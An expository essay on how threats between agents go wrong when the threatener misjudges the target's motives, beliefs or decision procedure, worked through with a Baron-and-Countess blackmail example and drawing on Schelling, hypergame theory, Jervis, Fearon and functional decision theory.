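# Mistaken threats between agents with imperfect models of each other

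## What is a threat between agents, and when is it a mistake?

An agent makes a threat when it declares that it will do something costly to both sides unless another agent, the target, complies, and it declares this only to change the target's behaviour. States threaten war, unions threaten strikes, and blackmailers threaten exposure. The agent making the threat, the threatener, hopes never to carry it out. Whether it has to carry it out depends on the target, and the threatener can only estimate what the target wants, what it believes and how it decides. This estimate is the threatener's model of the target, and such models are often wrong. A mistaken threat is one that the threatener would not have made if its model of the target had been correct, and it can end in harm that neither side wanted.

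*The Blackmail Equation* (Armstrong 2010) illustrates most of the difficulty with a small example, based on a model by the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A Baron and a Countess have had an affair. The Baron can demand hush money and declare that he will reveal the affair if the Countess refuses, but exposure would hurt him as badly as her. In the table, each pair gives the Baron's payoff first and the Countess's second.

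| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals | (−90, −110) | (−100, −100) |
| Baron stays silent | (10, −10) | (0, 0) |

If the Baron never makes a threat, he stays silent, she keeps her money, and both get 0.

Armstrong gives the Baron four tactics, each a rule for responding to what the Countess does. He can keep silent whatever she does or reveal the affair whatever she does, and in either case she has no reason to pay. He can reveal it only if she pays, so she doesn't. Or he can blackmail her, keeping silent if she pays and revealing the affair if she refuses. Under blackmail, the Countess gets −10 if she pays and −100 if she refuses, so she pays. The Baron chooses blackmail because no other tactic earns him anything.

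Among flawless reasoners the damage to the Baron himself makes no difference. Armstrong lets him vow to burn his palace and sell his children into slavery as well, since he will never have to do any of it. Once the Baron can be wrong about the Countess, the damage matters a great deal. Suppose he binds himself, so that a refusal leads to revelation for certain, and write *p* for his credence (his degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that she will pay. His expected payoff from threatening is

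10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 110*p* − 100.

The Baron gets 0 if he keeps quiet, so he gains by threatening only if *p* exceeds 100/110, or about 0.91. If he is 90 percent sure that the Countess will pay, he should not threaten her. If he has added the palace to the stakes and would lose 1,000 if she refused, he needs to be about 99 percent sure.

Let *q* be the Countess's credence that the Baron will carry out the threat if she refuses. She loses 10 if she pays and 100*q* on average if she refuses. So once he has threatened her, she does better to pay if *q* exceeds 0.1, even if she thinks he is probably bluffing.

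Raising the price lowers the Baron's threshold for making the threat but raises her threshold for giving in, so she is less likely to pay. If he asks for 50 instead of 10, he needs a credence of only two thirds that she will pay, but she now needs to think there is at least an even chance that he will carry out the threat.

The calculation also assumes that he keeps his word after she pays. If the Countess thinks he will reveal the affair anyway with probability *r*, her expected loss from paying is 10 + 100*r*, and she should pay only if *q* exceeds *r* by more than 0.1. If he seems certain to talk whether or not she pays, he gets nothing. He can also lose from an accidental leak. If he had to write the secret down to make the threat convincing, and this creates a one in ten chance that it leaks after she has paid, his expected gain is zero even when he is sure of the money.

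### Estimated risks and credible commitments

Treating blackmail as a matter of estimated risks goes back to a lecture Ellsberg gave in March 1959, published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). He drew up a payoff matrix in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the result or punish. He observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out harms the threatener or is irrational. The threatener therefore has to make the threat plausible enough, and Ellsberg named four ways to do it. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses by backing down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational, which is easiest if he actually is irrational.

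A larger demand requires a more believable threat, as in Ellsberg's story of a bank robber, which Carter (2011) retells in *The GOP*. The robber hands a teller a note demanding $5,000 and threatening to set off a hand grenade otherwise. The teller pays. The robber then notices more cash in the drawer and demands that too, but the teller refuses. The threat is as believable as before, but not believable enough for the larger demand. Because the payoffs and the risks are both subjective estimates, Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art and can't be worked out by logic alone.

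Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explained more fully how a threatener produces that belief. He defined a threatener as someone who asserts that he will do, in some contingency, what he would plainly prefer not to do if the contingency arose. A declaration alone is therefore worthless. If the Countess refuses, the Baron will not get the money whatever he does next, and revealing the affair only adds a loss of 100. Both of them can work this out. To be believed, he needs a commitment, a step that binds his later behaviour, and the commitment is credible if she has good reason to believe in it. Schelling's examples include staking one's reputation, signing a contract with a third party, and handing the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. The Baron might leave a sealed letter with a newspaper editor who will print it on Friday unless a receipt arrives.

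Schelling argued that a threat need not hurt the target more than the threatener. It works if the target believes it and would rather comply than suffer it. Slantchev (2014) makes the same argument in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence. In the example, the Baron and the Countess would suffer equally, yet the threat works if she believes it. The Baron's own loss still matters, because it determines how much being wrong about her would hurt him.

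Schelling derived a general condition for when a threat is worth making. Let *P* be the probability that the threat fails for any reason, and let *Y* be the threatener's loss from carrying it out, divided by his gain if it succeeds. If he is certain to carry out the threat when it fails, it is worth making only if (1 − *P*)/*P* is greater than *Y*. For the Baron, *Y* is 10, so the chance of success must again exceed 10/11. The target complies if the chance of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is the extra loss from being punished rather than complying, divided by what unpunished defiance would save. For the Countess, *X* is 90/10, or 9, so the threshold is 0.1.

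### Warnings, offers and force

In everyday speech, people use "threat" for several things that work differently. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police would want to do so anyway. Schelling called this a warning and kept "threat" for cases like telling the trespasser that she will shoot him, which she would not otherwise want to do. A warning gives true information about the speaker's incentives and needs no commitment, although others may still not believe it. If the Baron stood to earn 5 by selling his memoirs and told the Countess so, he would be giving her a warning, perhaps with an offer to change his plans for a price.

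An offer, or promise, rewards compliance, whereas a threat punishes refusal. According to Slantchev, a threat is a burden to its maker if it fails, and a promise is a burden if it succeeds. A threatener who is sure that his threat will work can therefore be careless about its size, but nobody can be as careless about the size of a promise. In practice the two are mixed. The Baron's demand includes a promise of silence, without which the Countess has no reason to pay.

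Schelling distinguished applying force from exploiting potential force, and the two are open to different mistakes because force removes the target's choice. A Baron who breaks into the Countess's house and takes the money has to know where she keeps it. If he threatens her instead, he has to know what she believes and wants, because she chooses whether to hand it over.

Telling a threat from an offer is harder, because the difference depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Extortion and trade negotiations* sets out conditions for extortion that refer to a default, the outcome if the extorter does nothing. The extorter must like the victim's surrender best of all, and must find carrying out the threat worse than both the default and backing down. The victim must find surrender worse than the default, and must also find the carried-out threat worse than the default. This last condition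 separates extortion from hard bargaining, where the worst a buyer can do is walk away and leave the seller where she started. The Baron's demand meets every condition if the default is silence and a payoff of 0 each.

The same payoffs describe a trade if the default is different. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the payoff structure of bargaining over gains from trade. If everyone in the Baron's circle tells everything, revelation is the default. Compared with that default, paid silence leaves the Baron 110 better off and the Countess 90 better off, so he is selling her his discretion.

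People disagree about defaults, often sincerely. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the American default was that Cuba had no nuclear missiles, while the Soviet default was that a country may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States did in Turkey. The same piece describes a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. This looks like blackmail, but less so if the couple strayed into a picture of something else and he charges a fee for suppressing it. If photographers who happen to work near trysting places make a living and the others change jobs, the trade as a whole comes to depend on hush money, even though none of the photographers planned to extort anyone.

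*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* raises a deeper doubt. By the time the Countess has to answer, the Baron has already approached her, so it is unclear why the outcome in which he never did should settle how she responds. The post guesses that "blackmail" labels the feeling of being unwilling to cooperate, and that the label hides whatever reasoning produced the feeling. One reader proposed a more usable test, which is to ask what the other agent would have done if it had not believed that its target responds to incentives. The Baron would have kept quiet, so his demand is a threat. The same reader noted a weakness in the test, which is that it rewards agents for changing themselves. If the Baron acquired a real taste for scandal, the test would class his threat as a warning.

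Legal philosophers use a moral baseline instead. For Berman, a conditional threat to do something impermissible is extortion, while a conditional threat to do something permissible is ordinarily just bargaining. He reserves "blackmail" for the exceptions, in which a person may do something but may not threaten to do it. This baseline helps to decide whom to punish, but the test based on incentives is better for working out why threats go wrong, because it concerns the threatener's reasons and a mistaken threat is a failure in those reasons. It also explains a common mistake, in which an agent thinks it is proposing a deal and expects haggling, but the target hears a threat and may refuse on principle.

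### How the Countess might decide

The 0.1 threshold assumes that the Countess starts her reasoning from the moment she learns of the threat, and philosophers disagree about whether she should.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences from now on. A Countess who follows CDT treats the threat as settled, since nothing she does tonight can undo it. She therefore compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 100*q* and pays if *q* is above 0.1. Armstrong's argument requires that she regard the Baron's tactic as a fixed fact she cannot influence, and that the Baron know she regards it this way. Her weakness is that anyone who understands her and can credibly commit to a threat can extort her.

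An updateless agent follows the policy that it would have judged best before learning its present situation. The updateless Countess therefore follows the policy she would have chosen before any demand arrived. If the Baron can foresee her policy, a policy of paying invites the threat and costs her 10, while a policy of refusing gives him no reason to threaten and costs her nothing. So she refuses even after the letter arrives, and even if she is certain that he will reveal the affair. At that point she accepts a loss of 100 to avoid paying 10. Her defence is that a Countess with this policy receives few such letters. That defence fails against an unresponsive threatener, one who makes his threat whatever her policy is. The case for a refusal policy, a policy of never giving in to threats, therefore depends crucially on how many unresponsive threateners there are.

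Functional decision theory (FDT) also leads to refusal, but for a different reason. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The Baron predicted the Countess's choice by working through her reasoning, more or less accurately. If her procedure yields "refuse", then he forecast "refuse" and had no motive to write. If he instead relied on gossip about other countesses, her reasoning played no part in his forecast, and she is back to comparing 10 with 100*q*.

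An updateless or FDT Countess who does get a letter is in an odd position, because her policy was supposed to prevent it. She can infer that the Baron misread her or never tried to read her at all.

The oddity can be made precise with a standard idea from game theory, the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Let the Baron choose whether to threaten or keep quiet, let the Countess choose a policy of paying or refusing, and suppose again that he always carries out a threat she defies. If he threatens and she pays, neither gains by changing alone, because he would drop from 10 to 0 and she would fall from −10 to −100. If he keeps quiet and her policy is to refuse, again neither gains by changing alone. So the game has two equilibria (leaving aside strategies that use chance), and the payoffs do not determine which one the players are in.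 If the Baron follows the first equilibrium and the Countess follows the second, the result is disaster, because he threatens, she refuses, and he carries out the threat.

### Mistakes and lost gambles

A carried-out threat does not prove that anyone made a mistake. Suppose the Countess really is unsettled, and the best possible model of her gives a 95 percent chance that she pays. Over a hundred such threats, the Baron would expect to collect 950 and lose 500. When she refuses, both of them suffer and he may regret the threat, but a correct model would have led him to make it anyway.

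Now suppose that the Countess decided years ago never to pay. The threat was mistaken given the facts, because a Baron who had modelled her correctly would not have made it. But if all his evidence supported a credence of 0.95 that she would pay, he reasoned well from a misleading record. He is at fault only if the evidence supported a lower credence. At a true chance of 0.8, a hundred threats bring in 800 and cost 2,000, but a Baron who convinces himself that the chance is 0.95 will keep thinking that each threat is a good bet. Recklessness can also go unnoticed, because a Baron who threatens without thinking has made no mistaken threat if the Countess he chooses happens to pay.

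A model of the target can be wrong about three things. One is the target's motives, which game theorists represent as payoffs over outcomes. The Baron assumes that the Countess would lose 100 if exposed. But if her husband already knows, she might lose only 8, and then she won't pay 10 to prevent exposure, however firmly the Baron has bound himself. Schelling noted that a threatener may completely misjudge the other side's payoffs, or may meet one of a few people whose preferences differ radically from everyone else's. Theorists use the term "hypergame" for a conflict in which each player has its own, possibly wrong, version of the game.

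The Baron can also get her payoffs exactly right but misjudge her decision procedure, which is how she gets from beliefs and motives to a choice. For example, he might think she is a CDT agent when she is updateless. The closest case in Schelling is a target who has already committed to refusing but failed to tell the threatener in time.

The third error concerns the Countess's beliefs about the Baron. The Baron knows that he has left the letter with the editor. But the Countess has known him for years as a man who never follows through, and she puts the chance that he will this time at 1 in 20. By her own rule she should refuse, since an expected loss of 5 is better than a certain loss of 10. She does, and on Friday the newspaper prints the letter. The Baron understood what she wanted and how she reasons, but he was wrong about how she saw him. Schelling counted this among the ordinary ways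 for a threat to fail, where the threatener commits himself but does not communicate the commitment convincingly.

His list has one more entry, a target who cannot comply, such as a rich man who is carrying no cash when he is robbed. Here the robber is wrong about the target's options, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of error.

These cases all look the same to the Baron, because he sees only a refusal, but they need different remedies. A more visible commitment may change the Countess's answer if she doubts his resolve, but not if she refuses as a matter of policy. If he mistakes her policy for doubt, he will make things worse by committing himself more firmly to a threat that was never going to work.

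## How does misjudging another agent's motives produce threats that should not have been made?

Suppose again that the Countess's husband already knows about the affair, and that she would lose only 5 from exposure, while the Baron thinks she would lose 100. She refuses to pay him 10 to avoid a loss of 5, so the letter appears on Friday and he loses 100.

Neither of them has reasoned badly. Game theorists usually assume that all players see the same game, know that the others see it too, and so on. In 1977 Bennett dropped this assumption and coined the word "hypergame", as Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015), in *Hypergame Theory*, recount. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, define a hypergame as a set of players *N* together with one perceived game for each player *i*:

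*H* = (*N*, {*G*ᵢ}), where *G*ᵢ = (*N*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ).

Here *N*ᵢ is the set of players that *i* thinks are involved, *A*ᵢ is the set of combined actions that *i* thinks are possible, and *R*ᵢ is the set of preferences that *i* attributes to each player, including itself. A player can be wrong about any of these. The Baron is wrong about one preference, the Countess's ranking of exposure against payment. If he is bound to carry out his threat, the two perceived games are as follows, with his payoff first.

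| | Countess pays if threatened | Countess refuses if threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Baron's game: he threatens | (10, −10) | (−100, −100) |
| Baron's game: he keeps quiet | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Countess's game: he threatens | (10, −10) | (−100, −5) |
| Countess's game: he keeps quiet | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The Baron threatens the Countess because in his game she does better to pay once threatened, but she refuses because in her game refusing is better. Each may then think the other is a fool. He can't see why anyone would accept a loss of 100 to save 10, and she can't see why he would threaten someone who was bound to refuse.

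If the Baron has not bound himself completely, he can still back down after the Countess refuses. He would lose 100 by revealing the affair, so he will back down unless he would lose more by doing so. If he has put up a forfeit of 50, he gives it up and says nothing, but if he has put up 150, he reveals the affair and loses 100. The larger forfeit would have made his threat more convincing to the Countess he imagined, but since the real one refuses anyway, it only doubles his loss.

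Theorists sort hypergames into levels. At level zero, everyone sees the same game. At level one, the players see different games but do not realise it, like the Baron and the Countess so far. At level two, at least one player knows that the views may differ. A Countess who realises that the Baron overestimates her loss can make sense of his letter and may try to correct him before Friday. At level three, players also consider what others believe about other players' views. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at this level because people seldom reason further.

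They define a hypergame Nash equilibrium strictly, as a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's perceived game. Silence from the Baron combined with a policy of refusal from the Countess meets this test, but a threat followed by a refusal is not an equilibrium in either game, so the strict definition excludes the outcome that needs explaining. *Modeling Systems of Holding Back as Hypergames* (Sasaki, Hämäläinen and Saarinen, 2015) uses a looser definition, in which each player only has to choose an action that belongs to some equilibrium of its own perceived game. Threatening belongs to an equilibrium of the Baron's game and refusing belongs to one of the Countess's, so the looser definition includes the disastrous outcome.

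Sasaki and colleagues also assume that players revise their view of the game only when something surprises them. In their example, a husband and wife would both like more romance, but each believes the other would not. Neither tries, so each sees the coldness they expected and neither corrects the mistake. The Baron does correct his, because her refusal surprises him. But if he had made the opposite mistake, and thought that exposure would cost her 5 when it would cost her 100, he would have kept quiet and never found out. Van Evera likewise observes in *What Were They Thinking?*, a set of course notes on the causes of war, that misperceptions sometimes prevent wars.

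A threat can also succeed despite an error, which then goes unnoticed. If exposure would cost the Countess 12, she pays the 10 the Baron demands, and he goes on believing that she would lose 100. When he demands 50 the following year, she refuses because exposure would cost her less.

In all these cases the Baron is certain of his own version of the game. He needed to be at least 91 percent sure that her husband didn't already know before making the threat, so he would have kept quiet if he had allowed even a one in ten chance that the husband knew.

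Governments also misjudge what their targets value. In *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Jervis describes how Theodore Roosevelt threatened to send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there attacked American property. Both factions thought American intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans. Jervis nevertheless thought such errors probably cause fewer failures than errors about whether the target believes the threat. This is hard to check, because either error can lead the target to refuse.

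### Fearful agents and aggressors

The Baron can also misjudge why the Countess is acting against him. Jervis built two models of war around such errors in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. The MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compare the two models.

In the spiral model, one side punishes the other in the false hope of improving its behaviour. The punishment frightens or angers the other side, which becomes more aggressive. The first side decides that it was too lenient and punishes harder, until a small quarrel brings them close to war. In the deterrence model, one side makes concessions in the same false hope. The other side sees the concessions as weakness, demands more, and ignores later warnings even though they are sincere.

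In the spiral model, an agent makes a mistaken threat because it takes a frightened neighbour for an aggressor. In the deterrence model, the aggressor makes the mistaken threat, because earlier concessions have led it to expect the other side to give in again.

A small calculation shows how an error about motives reverses the right policy. The Baron learns that the Countess has hired an investigator to look into his debts. She may be greedy and looking for something to use against him, or she may be afraid that he will talk and want some protection. He can threaten to reveal the affair unless she dismisses the investigator, or he can reassure her. A greedy Countess backs off if he threatens her, but if he reassures her she carries on and costs him 40. A frightened Countess backs off if he reassures her, but a threat confirms her fears, and she rushes to publish her own account of the affair,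 which costs him 100. If *a* is his credence that she is greedy, his expected payoffs are

threaten: −100(1 − *a*)
reassure: −40*a*.

He should threaten only if *a*, the probability that she is acting out of greed, is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.5 but he believes it is 0.8. He threatens because he expects to lose 20 on average, compared with 32 if he reassures her. At the correct probability of 0.5, he loses 50 on average by threatening and would have lost 20 by reassuring her. If instead the evidence supports 0.8 and he believes 0.5, he reassures her and loses 32 on average, when he would have lost 20 by threatening.

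An agent that assumes the worst about others' motives, even out of prudence, can make threats it should not. According to Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, American planners in the Cold War estimated their adversaries' intentions by combining the adversaries' capabilities with worst-case scenarios. A Baron who always assumes greed will threaten every frightened Countess he meets, which is the worst mistake he can make.

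A spiral keeps going because the reaction to a threat looks like proof that the threat was needed. One psychological explanation, from MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, is that policymakers underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe that circumstances forced it on them, and assume that the other side knows this. They therefore see hostility that they provoked as unprovoked malice.

Suppose the Baron initially thinks the Countess is equally likely to be greedy or frightened. He sends her a stern letter, and she hires a second investigator. He thinks a greedy Countess would do this half the time, but a frightened one only one time in ten, since he considers himself harmless. By Bayes' rule, his credence that she is greedy rises to 0.83, and he threatens her outright. But if a frightened Countess would in fact hire one nine times in ten, his credence should have fallen to 0.36.

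A mistaken belief that another state is cowardly is easier to correct than a mistaken belief that it is hostile. Another set of course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare considers a state that bullies its neighbour because it thinks the neighbour is cowardly. If the neighbour responds firmly, it disproves the belief, so the spiral slows down or never starts. The same response would seem to confirm a mistaken belief that the neighbour is hostile.

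The notes on the two models also give conditions for choosing between them. Firmness is safest against an agent that knows it is an aggressor, because that agent is only probing to see whether anyone has noticed. An agent that believes its claims are legitimate will take firmness as a provocation, even if nobody else thinks the claims have merit. Concessions are riskier when the other side is strong, because it is likely to think its threats produced them. They are also riskier when the thing conceded makes it easier for the other side to take more. So the Baron needs to know how the Countess sees herself as well as what she wants.

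### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, distinguish three kinds of error that people often call "misperception". Mistrust is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. Misperception is imperfect observation of its actions. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has observed in the past, or about how much it trusts others now. By these definitions, much of what Jervis called misperception is mistrust.

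They model mistrust with the security dilemma, a situation in which the steps that one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Two players each choose to be peaceful or aggressive. A normal player gets 1 if both are peaceful and 0 if both are aggressive. It gets *g*, which is less than 1, if it attacks a peaceful player, and it loses *l* if it is peaceful and the other attacks. A bad player always attacks. If a normal player believes that the other is bad with probability *μ*, and expects a normal opponent to be peaceful, it does best to be peaceful when

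(1 − *μ*) − *μl* ≥ (1 − *μ*)*g*, or *μ* ≤ (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*).

With *g* at one half and *l* at 1, the limit is one third. If either player's mistrust is higher than that, and both know it, both attack, even if both are normal and would prefer peace. A player that everyone trusts will still attack if it mistrusts the other, and the other will expect this and attack too. In the same way, two agents who would both rather leave each other alone may each threaten first, because each expects a threat from the other. Normal agents will suffer from this mistrust even when it is accurate, for example when an agent correctly believes that four in ten of those it meets are bad.

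Misperception matters when one player moves second and may misread what the first one did. Suppose the second player thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the first is bad, and mistakes a peaceful act for an attack 5 percent of the time. If it thinks it sees an attack, it raises that estimate to 69 percent and retaliates. With a 1 percent error rate, it would raise the estimate to 92 percent. Better observation makes mistakes rarer, but each one does more damage because the observer is more confident in what it saw. A threatener may therefore punish a target that complied, as when the Countess pays but the editor prints the letter because her receipt got lost in the post.

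This can happen even when everyone's motives are common knowledge. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a deterrence game in which an attacker would like to attack if it could avoid punishment, and a defender wants to punish attacks but not restraint. The defender always notices an attack but sometimes gets a false alarm. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would dismiss every alarm as false, and attacking would then be worthwhile. In equilibrium, therefore, the attacker attacks occasionally and the defender punishes some alarms, being indifferent about whether to punish each one. With the values of *g* and *l* used above, the defender is indifferent when an alarm has a one in three chance of being genuine, so two thirds of the punishments fall on an agent that had done nothing wrong. More frequent false alarms lead to more attacks as well as more punishment.

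An agent can also misjudge another's motives because it doesn't know what the other has been told. Suppose a servant falsely tells the Countess that the Baron has been telling the story at his club, and she ignores him at a dinner. He doesn't know what she has heard, so he takes this for unprovoked hostility and starts to think about threatening her. If he knew about the servant, he could excuse her behaviour and correct the mistake. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated games, normal players eventually make peace if both can see when one has misread the other, but a misreading that only one of them knows about can start a lasting conflict.

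### Why agents hide what they want

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained why two sides often aren't open about their motives, even though both would seem to gain by avoiding these errors. War harms both sides, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and they could find it if each knew how strong and determined the other was. But each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and can hope for a better deal by misrepresenting them. A Countess who would lose 100 wants the Baron to think she would lose only 5, so she will say that her husband already knows. A Countess whose husband really does know therefore can't convince the Baron by saying the same thing.

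Threateners have the opposite incentive, to seem more willing to fight than they are. Slantchev describes a game in which a challenger may be tough or weak. If the defender resists, a tough challenger attacks and a weak one backs down. The defender loses 10 by conceding and 15 in a war, and gains 10 if the challenger backs down, so she should resist if she thinks the chance that the challenger is tough is below 0.8. Suppose half of all potential challengers are tough. With Slantchev's payoffs, a quarter of the weak ones bluff in equilibrium, so exactly 80% of challenges come from tough challengers. The defender then resists half the challenges, and a quarter of all encounters end in war. In each of these wars, she would have conceded if she had known the challenger was tough, and the challenger would have preferred that too.

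Agents also disguise their motives through their actions. Two papers from 1982, *Reputation and Imperfect Information* by Kreps and Wilson and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* by Milgrom and Roberts, analysed an established firm that faces one potential competitor after another. The standard example is a chain store with branches in many towns. An ordinary store would rather share a market than fight a price war, so it would give way to a single rival. But the rivals think there is a small chance that the store is tough and will always fight, so an ordinary store can gain by fighting early rivals to pass for a tough one. The rivals expect this, and most stay out until few towns remain.

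Even two encounters can be enough. Suppose the Countess has two secrets and a different Baron has discovered each. Each Baron demands 10 and will lose 100 if he carries out his threat. She would lose 15 if either secret were exposed, so an ordinary Countess would pay a single blackmailer. But one Countess in fifty never pays, and the second Baron will see how she answers the first.

If ordinary Countesses always paid the first Baron, a refusal would show that a Countess never pays, and the second Baron would leave her alone. An ordinary Countess would then prefer to refuse, since losing 15 once is better than paying 10 twice. But if ordinary Countesses always refused, the second Baron would learn nothing from a refusal. He would threaten her anyway, and she would have done better to pay both times. In equilibrium, about 20 percent of ordinary Countesses refuse the first Baron. At that rate,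 a refusal raises the chance that a Countess never pays to 1 in 11, where the second Baron is indifferent about threatening her.

Counting both kinds, 22 percent of Countesses refuse the first Baron. His threat is worth making only if no more than about 9 percent refuse, so he should keep quiet. A Baron who forgets about the second blackmailer will make the mistaken threat even if he knows exactly how much exposure would harm a Countess and that only one in fifty never pays. He expects to gain 7.8 on average but loses 14.2. He has misjudged her motives because he left out what refusing him would save her later.

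A threatener can also build a reputation by carrying out a threat at a loss, so that the next target believes him. It is uncertain how well this works outside the models. Jervis pointed out that scholars did not know whether a reputation for resolve belongs to a leader, a government or a country, or how quickly it fades.

### Whether talk or inspection would remove the error

One objection is that the Baron and the Countess could simply talk, since words sometimes carry information even between adversaries. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) models crises in which a threatened state can do more than back down or stand firm, and finds that "cheap talk", statements that carry no direct penalty, can change beliefs about intentions. A state that comes to see another as hostile may build up its arms, look for new allies or strike first. This risk gives a state with little at stake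 a reason not to make hostile statements.

The Countess's claim about her husband has no such drawback. A signal of a motive is believable if agents with that motive would send it and agents without the motive either could not send it or would lose by sending it. A letter from her husband, dated last year and forgiving her, passes this test unless she could have forged it. An offer to call him in to hear the whole story fails the test, because a Countess who is bluffing can make the same offer. She knows that the Baron will decline, since he would lose 100 if she went through with it.

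Agents can also reveal their motives by taking a risk. Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd in which two players meet twice. A player that is peaceful at the first meeting may suffer for it, but if both are peaceful, each learns that the other is normal and they can cooperate at the second. With the same values of *g* and *l* as before, meeting twice raises the highest level of mistrust at which peace is possible from one third to three fifths. The calculation assumes that bad players always attack at once. A patient aggressor might behave well at the first meeting to exploit the second, so peace at the first meeting is convincing only if an aggressor would lose more by it than he could gain later.

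In some models, a mediator who can commit in advance to how he will use what each side tells him does as well as one who could impose a settlement. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite a result by Fey and Ramsay that mediation does not help if each side's private information concerns only its own payoffs. The Countess's secret is of this kind, since it concerns only how much exposure would harm her.

Inspection could avoid the problem of trust, but the target may have good reason not to want it. Suppose that one Countess in ten would lose only 5 from exposure and the rest would lose 100. A Baron who can't tell them apart threatens nobody, because a 90 percent chance of being paid is just too low to justify a threat. If the Countesses with little to lose can prove it by showing their husbands' letters, they will, and the Baron will learn that every Countess without a letter is vulnerable. He will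 then threaten all of those without letters, and they will all pay. Removing the Baron's error therefore leaves nine Countesses in ten worse off by 10.

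## What goes wrong when an agent misjudges how another agent makes decisions?

The Baron can know exactly how much exposure would hurt the Countess and still be wrong about how she will respond to his threat. A CDT Countess pays, while an updateless or FDT Countess with the same preferences may refuse. If the Baron threatens her because he wrongly expects her to pay, they each lose 100, but if he wrongly expects her to refuse, he makes no threat and only misses a chance to collect 10.

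### The argument for refusing

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue for refusing to pay with an example they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she starts the program, she can't stop it herself. She predicts perfectly whether the target would pay, and she starts the program only if the target would.

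A CDT agent who gets the letter pays, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that an agent should choose the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen, also pays. The blackmailer foresees this, so it sends letters to both.

An FDT agent compares different things. In simplified form, the two rules are

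A CDT agent chooses the *a* with the highest E(*V* | do(act = *a*), letter), while an FDT agent chooses the *a* with the highest E(*V* | do(output on seeing the letter = *a*)).

*V* is the value of the outcome, E is its expected value, and "do" means fixing one thing and working out what else changes. When a CDT agent imagines a different act, it lets only later events change, whereas an FDT agent imagining a different output also lets the blackmailer's prediction change. The FDT agent refuses to pay because the letter never comes if its output is "refuse", while an output of "pay" brings the letter and loses it $1,000.

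A CDT agent sees the advantage of being a refuser only before the blackmailer makes her prediction. At that point it would gladly pay for a binding commitment to refuse, but after the prediction it would not accept one even for free. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, since they think a correct theory should not give its followers a reason to abandon it. The Baron therefore needs to know more than which theory the Countess follows, because a CDT Countess who signed a binding contract last year to refuse will refuse him too.

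The Baron also can't safely infer the Countess's decision procedure from how she handled some other demand. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter only if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. An EDT agent pays, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If the Baron hears that the Countess threw away such a letter, he may conclude that she never gives in, but if she follows CDT, she will pay him.

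### How well does the threatener have to read the target?

Real threateners make mistakes. Suppose the Baron reads the Countess's policy correctly with probability *a*, threatens her if he reads her as a payer, and always carries out his threat if she refuses. If her policy is to pay, he threatens her with probability *a*, and she loses 10*a* on average. If her policy is to refuse, he threatens her only when he misreads her, and she loses 100(1 − *a*) on average. Refusing is better when

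100(1 − *a*) < 10*a*, or *a* > 10/11.

An updateless Countess refuses to pay if the Baron's accuracy is above about 0.91. This matches his own threshold for making a threat only because exposure would hurt them both equally. If he is right 95 percent of the time, she loses 5 on average by refusing and 9.5 by paying. If he is right 85 percent of the time, she loses 15 by refusing and 8.5 by paying, so she pays.

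Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for mistaken threats. In their example, the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and, by mistake, a few people who wouldn't. At an error rate of 0.09 percent, refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 cost of paying, so an FDT agent refuses. They add that the agent would pay at an error rate of 0.011 percent, but this must be a slip, probably for 0.11 percent, because refusing costs less than paying at any rate below 0.1 percent.

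More generally, if the Countess would lose *L* from exposure and the Baron demands *d*, refusal is the better policy only if he reads her correctly with a probability above *L*/(*L* + *d*). When *L* is 100, this threshold is two thirds for a demand of 50 and about 99 percent for a demand of 1. A policy of refusal is therefore hardest to justify when the demand is small and the threatened harm is great. A Baron who wants money from updateless Countesses should ask for little and build a reputation as a poor judge of character.

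The limit also falls if he might be bluffing. If he carries out a defied threat with probability *q*, she should refuse when *a* exceeds 10*q*/(1 + 10*q*). This limit is five sixths when *q* is one half, and one half when *q* is 0.1. At an accuracy of one half, his predictions are no better than a coin toss, so her policy has no influence on whether he writes. The updateless Countess then follows the same rule as the CDT Countess, which is to pay if *q* is above 0.1.

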